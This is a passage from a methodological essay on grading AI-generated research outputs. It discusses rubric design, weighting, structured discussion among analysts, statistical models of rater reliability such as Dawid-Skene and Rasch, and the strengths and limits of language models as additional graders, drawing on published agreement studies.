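3. If the point is right, would it change the cost-effectiveness estimate by at least 10%?

Two analysts would probably agree on these three questions much more often than on "useful". But three critiques that GiveWell's staff chose to keep in the 2025 pilot would probably have failed. The one about by-products of chlorination fails the first question, because the water team already had the issue on its list. The one about chlorine dispensers and piped water fails the second, because the focus groups it cited don't exist. The one about falsified syphilis medicines would probably fail the third, because the researcher expected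 only a modest effect. Each was worth keeping for a reason that the questions don't cover, such as how little time GiveWell had spent on the subject. An organisation could add a question for each reason, but it only knows about these reasons because people first graded without the rubric.

Rubric designers can make this worse by treating disagreement as a defect. *FinProBench* (2026), a test of AI agents in finance, revises or removes criteria on which two evaluators disagree. Revising them is reasonable, but removing them can change who wins. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), for example, three readers scored Korean essays by students and AI models on a 100-point rubric. The AI essays earned more points for organisation and formal features. Student essays had the highest or joint-highest average for creativity and natural phrasing, the criteria on which the readers agreed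 least. Deleting those criteria would have made the rubric more reliable but also increased the AI essays' lead.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, measured how much a careful rubric misses. Scientists set out the conditions that a follow-up to one of their own papers would have to meet, and these became a rubric. The scientists then read follow-up papers by AI agents and criticised them in their own words. The rubric covered all 41 of their criticisms about whether a paper had met its stated goal, and an AI judge using it agreed with the scientists every time. The rubric covered 75% of the 73 criticisms about scientific quality and impact, and the judge agreed with the scientists on 64% of those. The judge therefore reproduced about 48% of what the scientists said about quality and impact. Lee and colleagues designed the rubric to check whether a paper met its goal,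 not to assess its quality, so an organisation would be wrong to read the score as a measure of good science.

### Choosing the weights

The designer also has to choose how much each criterion counts, even if the choice is to weight them equally, and the weights can determine the winner. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) found that weighting criteria by importance predicted people's preferences up to 5.79% better than weighting them equally.

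*DRACO* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each research task about 39 yes-or-no criteria, with weights from +20 for an important fact to −500 for dangerous medical advice. Because the choice of weights is subjective, the paper also reports the unweighted share of criteria that each AI system passed. The systems ranked much the same with or without the weights.

Fixed weights don't remove the differences between people, because graders also score the individual criteria differently. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) used raters' scores on separate criteria to predict which of two responses they preferred overall. Predictions from a rater's own scores pointed to the wrong response in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons, compared with 28.8% for predictions from the average of other raters' scores on the same criteria.

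Good rubrics also take a long time to write. An expert with AI assistance needed 45 to 60 minutes to draft each of *DRACO*'s rubrics, before a second expert reviewed it. At that rate, drafting alone would take 27 to 36 hours for the 36 tasks in the five-analyst plan, which would cancel out much of the grading time the rubrics were supposed to save. Writing them makes more sense for a test that an organisation will repeat with every new model.

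### Grade alone, compare reasons, grade again

Discussion can settle disagreements that the rules didn't settle in advance, mainly by letting analysts share facts. If four analysts give a memo 8 and a fifth gives it 2 after discovering that the main study it cites doesn't exist, the average is 6.8 and the memo looks decent. Once the fifth analyst shows the others what is wrong, they will lower their scores.

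Discussion makes the analysts' scores less independent. Suppose five analysts' errors are independent, but one analyst speaks first and the other four move halfway towards that score. The first analyst's opinion now makes up 60% of the panel's average, and each of the others' makes up 10%. The variance of the average is 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.40 of a single analyst's variance, compared with 0.20 without the discussion, so the average is only as precise as one from 2.5 independent analysts. The discussion also halves all the gaps between the scores, which makes the agreement statistics look much better.

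Analysts should grade alone first and write down a short reason for each score. They can then compare reasons, preferably before anyone hears the numbers, and grade again in private. In the Delphi method of forecasting, which is similar, experts revise anonymous estimates after seeing a summary of everyone's answers. If time is limited, a team can discuss just the large differences in scores. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), two raters score the same ten AI responses from 0 to 3 and discuss any difference of two points or more. They do this before the main grading, so they can agree on what the scale means without influencing each other's scores on the outputs that count.

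In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), two people judged 120 conversations between a customer and an AI agent. On one question, whether the agent had followed company policy, they agreed in 65% of the conversations. They then met once and decided that an agent who corrects a mistake before the conversation ends has complied. After that, both graded all 120 again on their own.

| | Before the meeting | After |
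|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 65.0% | 74.2% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

The new rule made "complied" the right answer more often, so the two graders would have agreed more often by chance alone. The published coefficients imply that their agreement on "did not comply" fell from at least about 60% to about 46%. Some of that fall is because violations had become rarer, but the meeting hadn't made the graders better at spotting the same violations.

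When the two analysts met again to settle their remaining disagreements, they found that the rules didn't cover customers who confirm a request and then leave before the agent carries it out. This gap affected seven conversations, and averaging the scores would never have revealed it. Settling everything was a lot of work, though, because the analysts still disagreed on at least one of three questions in 62 of the 120 conversations.

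It is harder to find out whether people who change their scores are right to do so. When the Allen Institute's experts changed their scores to agree with an AI judge, for example, no answer key could show which of them had missed something and which had deferred to the judge. An organisation can learn a bit more by asking analysts who change a score to name the fact that changed their mind. If they can't name one, the first score is probably the better measure of what they think.

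Agreement statistics should come from the scores analysts gave before discussing the outputs. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) does this on the grounds that these scores show how reliable the rubric is, whereas scores revised after discussion show a consensus. If a meeting settles every dispute, agreement is 100% however bad the rubric was. It is usually better to base the decision itself on the revised scores, as long as the organisation keeps both sets.

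### What to do with 8, 8 and 2

Suppose three analysts have graded a memo about a malaria vaccine and given it 8, 8 and 2 out of 10. There are several ways to combine the scores:

| Method | Result | Effect of the 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | Lowers the result by two points |
| Median | 8 | None, and a 7 would have given the same result |
| Majority, with 6 or more counting as useful | Useful | The other two outvote it |
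| Senior arbiter | Depends on the arbiter | The arbiter hears the reasons and decides |
| All the scores | 8, 8, 2 | Stays visible |

The right choice depends on why the third analyst gave a 2.

The third analyst's score of 1 may be an error. If that analyst thought 1 was the best possible score, all three analysts meant to score the memo highly, and the median is still high without anyone having to investigate. But when errors follow a normal distribution, the median of three scores has about a third more variance than the mean.

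Perhaps the third analyst builds cost models and the memo contains no costs. All three scores are then correct. The mean of 6 fairly summarises the average benefit, while the median and the majority vote hide the problem. The organisation should report all three scores and note that the memo does not help with cost modelling.

Or the third analyst is the only one who looked up the main trial and found that it doesn't exist. In that case, the 2 is the only score based on a correct reading, and every automatic method in the table gives too high a result. A veto for factual errors is needed here.

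No formula can distinguish these cases, because the scores are the same in all of them. Someone has to read the reason for the 2, which takes a minute if the analyst wrote it down. A senior arbiter can do this and, unlike a single expert grader, hears the case for each score first. But an arbiter who decides that the memo is useful "overall" replaces three people's needs with one person's opinion. It is safer to let the arbiter rule on errors and leave scores unchanged where they differ because people's needs differ.

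### Estimating who is reliable

With hundreds of items, nobody can read the reasons for every score. Statistical models can instead estimate the items and the graders together, using only the pattern of scores. The best-known model for categories comes from the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene, who published it in 1979. It assumes that each item has one true category and that each grader has fixed error rates. For critiques that are either useful or not, it works like this:

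1. Start with the votes. If two of three analysts call a critique useful, give it a 67% chance of being useful.
2. Use these chances to estimate what share of all critiques are useful, how often each analyst says "useful" about useful critiques, and how often about useless ones.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the chance that each critique is useful, so that the votes of more accurate analysts count for more.
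4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Say the model ends up estimating that 30% of the critiques are useful. Analysts A and B each say "useful" about 80% of the useful critiques but also about 40% of the useless ones. Analyst C says it about 90% of the useful ones and 5% of the useless ones. If A and B call a critique useful and C doesn't, the two possibilities compare as follows:

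- useful: 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.019
- not useful: 0.70 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.106

The chance that the critique is useful is 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.106), or about 15%. A majority vote would have accepted it.

The model has no answer key, so it can estimate each grader's accuracy only from how the graders agree with one another. It assumes that graders' errors are independent once the true category is known. If A and B both fail to check citations, they will approve the same bad critiques, and the model may treat C's correct grades as errors. Estimates are also less reliable for rare categories. If only ten critiques in a hundred are useful, the estimate of how often an analyst recognises a useful one is based on about ten cases.

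### Correcting for severity

For scores on a scale, psychologists and exam boards often use the many-facet Rasch model. It extends a model by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, and "facets" are the things that influence a score, such as the output, the criterion and the grader. For each step up the scale, the model says:

log(chance of score k / chance of score k − 1) = output quality − criterion difficulty − grader severity − threshold for k

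The threshold describes how hard it is to get from one score to the next. In some versions, each grader has their own thresholds. A grader who avoids the ends of the scale has thresholds that are far apart, because an output has to be very good or very bad to get a score outside the middle.

Suppose an output has a quality of 1.0, and the criterion's difficulty and the threshold between 3 and 4 are both zero. Analyst A is lenient, with a severity of −0.5, and analyst B is strict, with a severity of 1.0. For A, the right-hand side is 1.5, so the odds of a 4 rather than a 3 are e^1.5, or about 4.5 to 1. For B, the right-hand side is zero, so the odds are even. If A gives the output a 4 and B gives it a 3, their difference in severity can explain the gap even if they have the same opinion of the output.

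To estimate all these values, software starts with rough guesses, calculates how likely the actual scores would be under those guesses, and adjusts them until it can't improve the fit. The analysts have to overlap in what they grade, because the model can't correct the scores if each analyst grades a different tool. If all the analysts grade all the outputs, subtracting each analyst's average achieves most of what the model does. The Rasch model is most useful in between, when analysts have graded different sets of outputs with some in common.

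### A correction that changed the ranking

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2025), a paper for an April 2026 workshop, applied this model to ratings OpenAI had collected for a 2020 study. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of news articles for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly versions of AI models, plus human-written summaries and extracts of each article's first three sentences. Where two people had rated the same summary, weighted kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy.

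Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale, while most of the others gave many 7s.

The correction changed which AI model ranked first. By raw averages, the best was T5, a model with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), followed by one that OpenAI had trained on human-written summaries of news articles. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback, one with only 1.3 billion parameters, ranked above both of them and above the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some models had looked strong only because lenient raters scored them.

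That explanation doesn't fit well with how OpenAI collected the ratings. Most raters scored all 19 summaries for each article they rated, as in a shared design, so their severity should largely cancel out of the ranking. The change may come partly from the Rasch scale, which stretches small differences near the top of the 7-point scale, where many of these scores fell. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted the correction separately for each source, because a joint version didn't work on these data. Separate fits can have different zero points, which makes comparisons between them less reliable. They call their results a proof of concept, and there is no evidence outside the ratings to show which ranking is right. The evidence that raters differ in severity and in how they use the scale is much stronger than the evidence for the new ranking.

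### The assumption of a true score

Dawid and Skene's model and the Rasch model both assume that each item has one true value, either a category or a position on a single scale of quality. In both models, any other influence on a score comes from the grader's error rate, severity or thresholds, or from chance. These assumptions suit questions with a correct answer, such as whether a citation exists, and prescriptive guidelines, but not perspectivist research.

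Usefulness often has no single true value either. In the team of eight, three analysts need a search tool and five don't. If all eight graded a hundred of the tool's results, Dawid and Skene's model could easily label most results as not useful and the three analysts who like them as inaccurate. The Rasch model could treat the same three as lenient and subtract their leniency. Either way, the analysis would remove the information the organisation asked eight people to provide.

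It helps if the three analysts grade several kinds of output, including some they have no special need for. Their need for the search tool then shows up as a gap between the scores they give its results and the scores the Rasch model predicts, and is not mistaken for leniency. The organisation can correct for severity and ask the analysts about the largest remaining gaps.

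## Language models as additional graders

Correcting for severity and weighing different opinions both require several people to grade the same outputs, and many teams can spare only one or two. Language models could supply the missing opinions for very little money. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, collected 129,770 scores from five models in 24 hours for $237, or about a fifth of a cent per score. At four minutes each, the pace of GiveWell's reviewers, people would have needed about 8,650 hours. (The texts were short. A model that has to read a long report and look up its sources costs considerably more.)

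On some tasks, models also agree with individual people about as well as people agree with each other. For *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on everyday digital work, two people and GPT-5.4 scored the same 72 parts of a rubric. Kappa was 0.64 between the people and 0.63 on average between the model and a person. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), kappa was 0.62 between people, and the model's kappas with the three annotators were 0.60, 0.69 and 0.70. But agreement varied by criterion, and on two it was so low that the researchers used the model's scores only for qualitative description.

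An extra analyst improves an average score only if that analyst's errors are at least partly independent of everyone else's. These results make a model look comparable to another human analyst, but they can't show whether its errors are independent, because they measure its agreement with only one person at a time.

### Asking the same model twice

A model's consistency is easy to measure because a model that starts afresh has no memory of its first score, while an analyst regrading a memo may remember it. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) gave three models identical instructions three times, asking them to judge whether summaries were faithful to the original article and which of two chatbot conversations was better. The first two columns of figures show how closely each model's three sets of judgments agreed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. The other columns show how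 often each model matched the human label on summaries, with faithful and unfaithful summaries counting equally.

| Model | Alpha, summaries | Alpha, chats | Accuracy, one run | Majority of three runs | Randomness off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

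Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61% of the chat comparisons. Taking the majority verdict from three runs is a simple improvement that helped every model a little. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that turning off the randomness in a model's output hurts its accuracy, but the evidence is weak because the drops of 0.2 to 0.7 points are no larger than the usual variation between runs. The experiments also don't show that people would have been more consistent, since the datasets contain no repeated human grades.

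Those models are old, but some newer ones still vary. In Han and Kim's study, GPT-6 Luna's repeated grades of news summaries differed about 25% of the time, while Claude Haiku 4.5's hardly ever did with randomness off.

Repeating identical instructions also does not show how wording affects the scores. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, had GPT-4.1 sort 90 items into four categories. When Mao repeated the instructions exactly, 93% to 97% of the answers stayed the same, with a kappa of at least 0.91. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning lowered kappa to 0.68. Replacing the category names with neutral codes, while leaving the definitions unchanged, lowered it to 0.57. The model evidently relied on what the names suggested as well as on the definitions. An organisation that uses a model to grade "usefulness" should therefore expect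 different scores if it renames the criterion "value".

A model can also score consistently but inaccurately. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored 300 short AI answers from 0 to 100, and two small models each scored every answer three times. One model gave the same score all three times for 97% of the answers, and the other did so for 92%. Yet their scores correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the people's average, and were on average 23 and 10 points higher than the people's scores.

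Noisy human grades can't explain this, because the grades of any two of the nine people correlated at 0.97 on average. Experts who grade research reports or reviews agree far less, so the answers must have been unusually easy to rank, or the annotators must have shared a very clear standard. The result is weak evidence about today's best models, because both judges were small enough to run on a personal computer and the answers came from a version of GPT-2, a 2019 model. But it does show that an organisation shouldn't accept a model as a grader just because its scores are repeatable.

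### Closer to each other than to people

Mao's 90 items were research questions in astronomy that automated systems had generated from older papers. Seven raters independently read abstracts of later papers and decided whether those papers had answered each question, partly addressed it, raised it without answering it, or ignored it. The raters were a non-expert who had created one of the systems, a professional annotation team counted as one rater, and five language models.

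| Pair of raters | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| The non-expert and the professionals | 0.17 |
| A model and the professionals | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| A model and the non-expert | −0.03 to 0.10 |
| Two models | 0.20 to 0.71 |

Mao notes that every model agreed with the professionals at least as well as the non-expert did, but the models hardly agreed with the non-expert. Averaged over both human raters, only GPT-4.1's agreement matched the 0.17 between the two people. With just two human raters, that figure may reflect these individuals more than people in general. Mao attributes the low agreement to categories too vague for careful readers to apply in the same way, and recommends measuring agreement between people before testing any model against them.

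The high agreement between models had more than one cause. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo had the highest kappa, 0.71, partly because both avoided the category "answered". Each used it for at most four of the 90 questions, compared with 25 for GPT-4.1. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used all the categories and still gave the same label to 67 of the 90 questions, for a kappa of 0.60. Testing the models only against each other would have made the grading look more than three times as reliable as the agreement between people suggests.

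The gap is smaller when the task is clearer. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) tested how well models translate by having them turn English sentences into another language and back. Three professional linguists and three small models from different companies then scored 300 of the results from 1 to 5 for how much of the meaning had survived. Alpha was 0.69 among the linguists and 0.82 among the models. The average correlation was 0.71 between two linguists, 0.83 between two models and 0.65 between a linguist and a model.

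The models' average score correlated at 0.78 with the linguists' average. Burkert and colleagues consider this at least as good as the agreement among the linguists, but this compares averages with individual scores, and averages are less noisy. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a second panel of three linguists would have reached about 0.88. The published correlations also imply that one additional linguist would have correlated with the average of the other three at about 0.79. So the three models' average matched the linguists' about as well as one more linguist would have, which is still good value at the models' price. Adding more models of the same kind would have raised the 0.78 by only 0.02 or 0.03.

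More models add so little because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so by the formula for correlated graders the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent models with the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. In about half of the unanimous errors, the nine models reported a contradiction where most people saw none.

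Choosing models from different companies only partly reduces the errors they share. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families. Even at 0.34, an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about three independent ones. In Kohli's panel, the difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs was just 0.05, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

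Agreement between models can also increase without their grades getting any better. Han and Kim found the parts of a rubric on which five models disagreed most and had one of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite them more clearly. On news summaries, alpha among the models rose by 0.07, but their agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change. On medical conversations and chatbot dialogue, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the study's criteria. A team that revises its rubric until the models agree may therefore not bring the models' grades any closer to its analysts' grades.

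A team should also keep the models' scores separate from the analysts' scores. If five analysts and nine models grade a memo and the team averages all 14 scores, the models get 64% of the weight, although together they may provide only as much information as two or three independent graders.

### What an overall match can hide

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed three studies in which people and models had graded software texts. In one study, six people scored 400 commit messages, the short notes in which programmers describe a change to their code. The table shows agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, on how well a message explains why the programmer made the change. GPT-4's figure is its agreement with the median of the six people's scores.

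| Messages | Share | GPT-4 | People with each other | One person with the median of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| All six people gave the same score | 21% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scores differed by one point | 29% | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Scores differed by two points or more | 50% | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

The last column gives a fairer comparison because each person in turn takes the model's place. There, GPT-4 is slightly behind people overall. GPT-4 is ahead in the top row, 0.75 to 0.69, but it is compared with a median, which is steadier than any one person's score, while people are compared with one another.

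GPT-4 also did badly on the messages that people found easiest to agree about, which the overall figure does not show. Its alpha on them was only 0.58. People's alpha was 1.00 by definition, because these were the messages on which everyone agreed. He and colleagues therefore repeated the test with groups defined by the other five people's scores. The remaining person's agreement on the easy messages fell to 0.76, and GPT-4 was still significantly below it. Three newer models had alphas between −0.03 and 0.30 on the unanimous messages, but the scores there were heavily skewed, which lowers alpha even if most scores match.

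The difference between GPT-4's 0.63 and a person's 0.57 on the most contested messages is not statistically significant. Larger leads on contested items can be misleading, because choosing texts on which people disagreed guarantees that their agreement will look poor next to any outsider's. Suppose three people give a text 1, 3 and 5. A model that gives every text a 3 matches the median exactly and is never more than two points from anyone, while two of the people are four points apart. On summaries of computer code, He and colleagues confirmed this effect by putting a person in the model's place and using the other two people's disagreement to select the contested summaries. The person's lead was at least as large as GPT-4-turbo's.

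When analysts grade usefulness, the outputs they disagree on are often the ones that matter. If they give a memo 8, 8 and 2, a model's score of 8 matches the median but doesn't show that one analyst can't use the memo. He et al. recommend keeping human review for contested items, but it is hard to know which items are contested before people have graded them. Disagreement among models is a poor guide, since it correlated at only 0.30 with disagreement among people in Kohli's study.

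### Dividing the work

Models are most promising for questions that can be settled by looking something up, such as whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, or whether GiveWell's report already discusses the point. In *EverydayBench*, GPT-5.4 and a person had an average kappa of 0.71 on whether web pages supported an agent's claims, compared with 0.81 between two people. That agreement is high enough for a model to do the first pass, with a person checking anything that would lead to a veto. Tiwari's small models also did best on factual questions, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.68, but did much worse on writing, with correlations of 0.16 and 0.13.

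Having a model compare tools is safer than having it decide whether a single output is good enough, because its general severity cancels out if it grades every tool. Mao used three judge models to check four conclusions about which system was better. Some comparisons ended in a tie at zero, but none reversed. A judge might still favour output from its own company. In *M-GATE* this bias was only 0.025 points on a five-point scale, though a team should measure it again on its own task.

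Before relying on a model, the organisation needs a sample of human grades. Two analysts could grade 100 critiques in about seven hours each, and then check four things:

1. **Whether the analysts agree with each other.** If their kappa on a factual criterion is 0.17, they should repair the question before testing a model on it.
2. **Whether the model agrees with each analyst about as well as the other analyst does.** They should calculate this separately for each criterion, and look at the model's mistakes on the critiques where both analysts gave the same answer.
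3. **Whether the model rejects planted failures.** Mao paired each astronomy question with papers that belonged to another question. GPT-4.1 still reported that the papers had dealt with the question in 20% of cases, compared with 74% for the right papers. GiveWell could similarly attach critiques of bed nets to its water report.
4. **Whether the scores survive a change of wording.**

Passing these tests would justify using the model to grade on the criteria the analysts tested, but not treating it as another analyst. The model has no information about an analyst's background, current work or experience of using a critique unless someone writes it down. It also makes no grantmaking decisions that a critique could improve, so its score for usefulness can only be a prediction of what somebody else would say.

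Predictions can still be valuable, and better ones may be possible. An organisation could give a model each analyst's current projects, past scores and reasons, and ask it to predict that analyst's next score. This would at least give the model information about the reader that a generic model lacks. The evidence so far is discouraging but thin. The models that Balepur and colleagues tested had examples of each user's likes and dislikes, and still failed to predict satisfaction. Using stronger models alone has not reliably helped either. When He and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, they found no consistent gain over the models in the original studies. In Mao's study, the two newest models agreed with the professionals slightly less than GPT-4.1 did. But the companies that make these models have since released stronger ones, and none of these studies gave a model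 hundreds of scores from one colleague along with detailed information about that colleague's work.

The five-analyst plan would provide the data for a small test. Each analyst grades 18 outputs from their own tasks and 18 from the common tasks. The model could use an analyst's scores and reasons for the first 18 to predict their scores for the other 18, making 90 predictions in all. The test would compare these predictions with two simple guesses, the analyst's average on the first 18 and the average of the other four analysts' scores for the same output. If the model beats only the analyst's average, its predictions reflect something about the outputs but may reflect nothing particular to the analyst. If it also beats the colleagues' average, it can probably predict some of that analyst's individual needs, though perhaps not after the analyst moves to a different programme.
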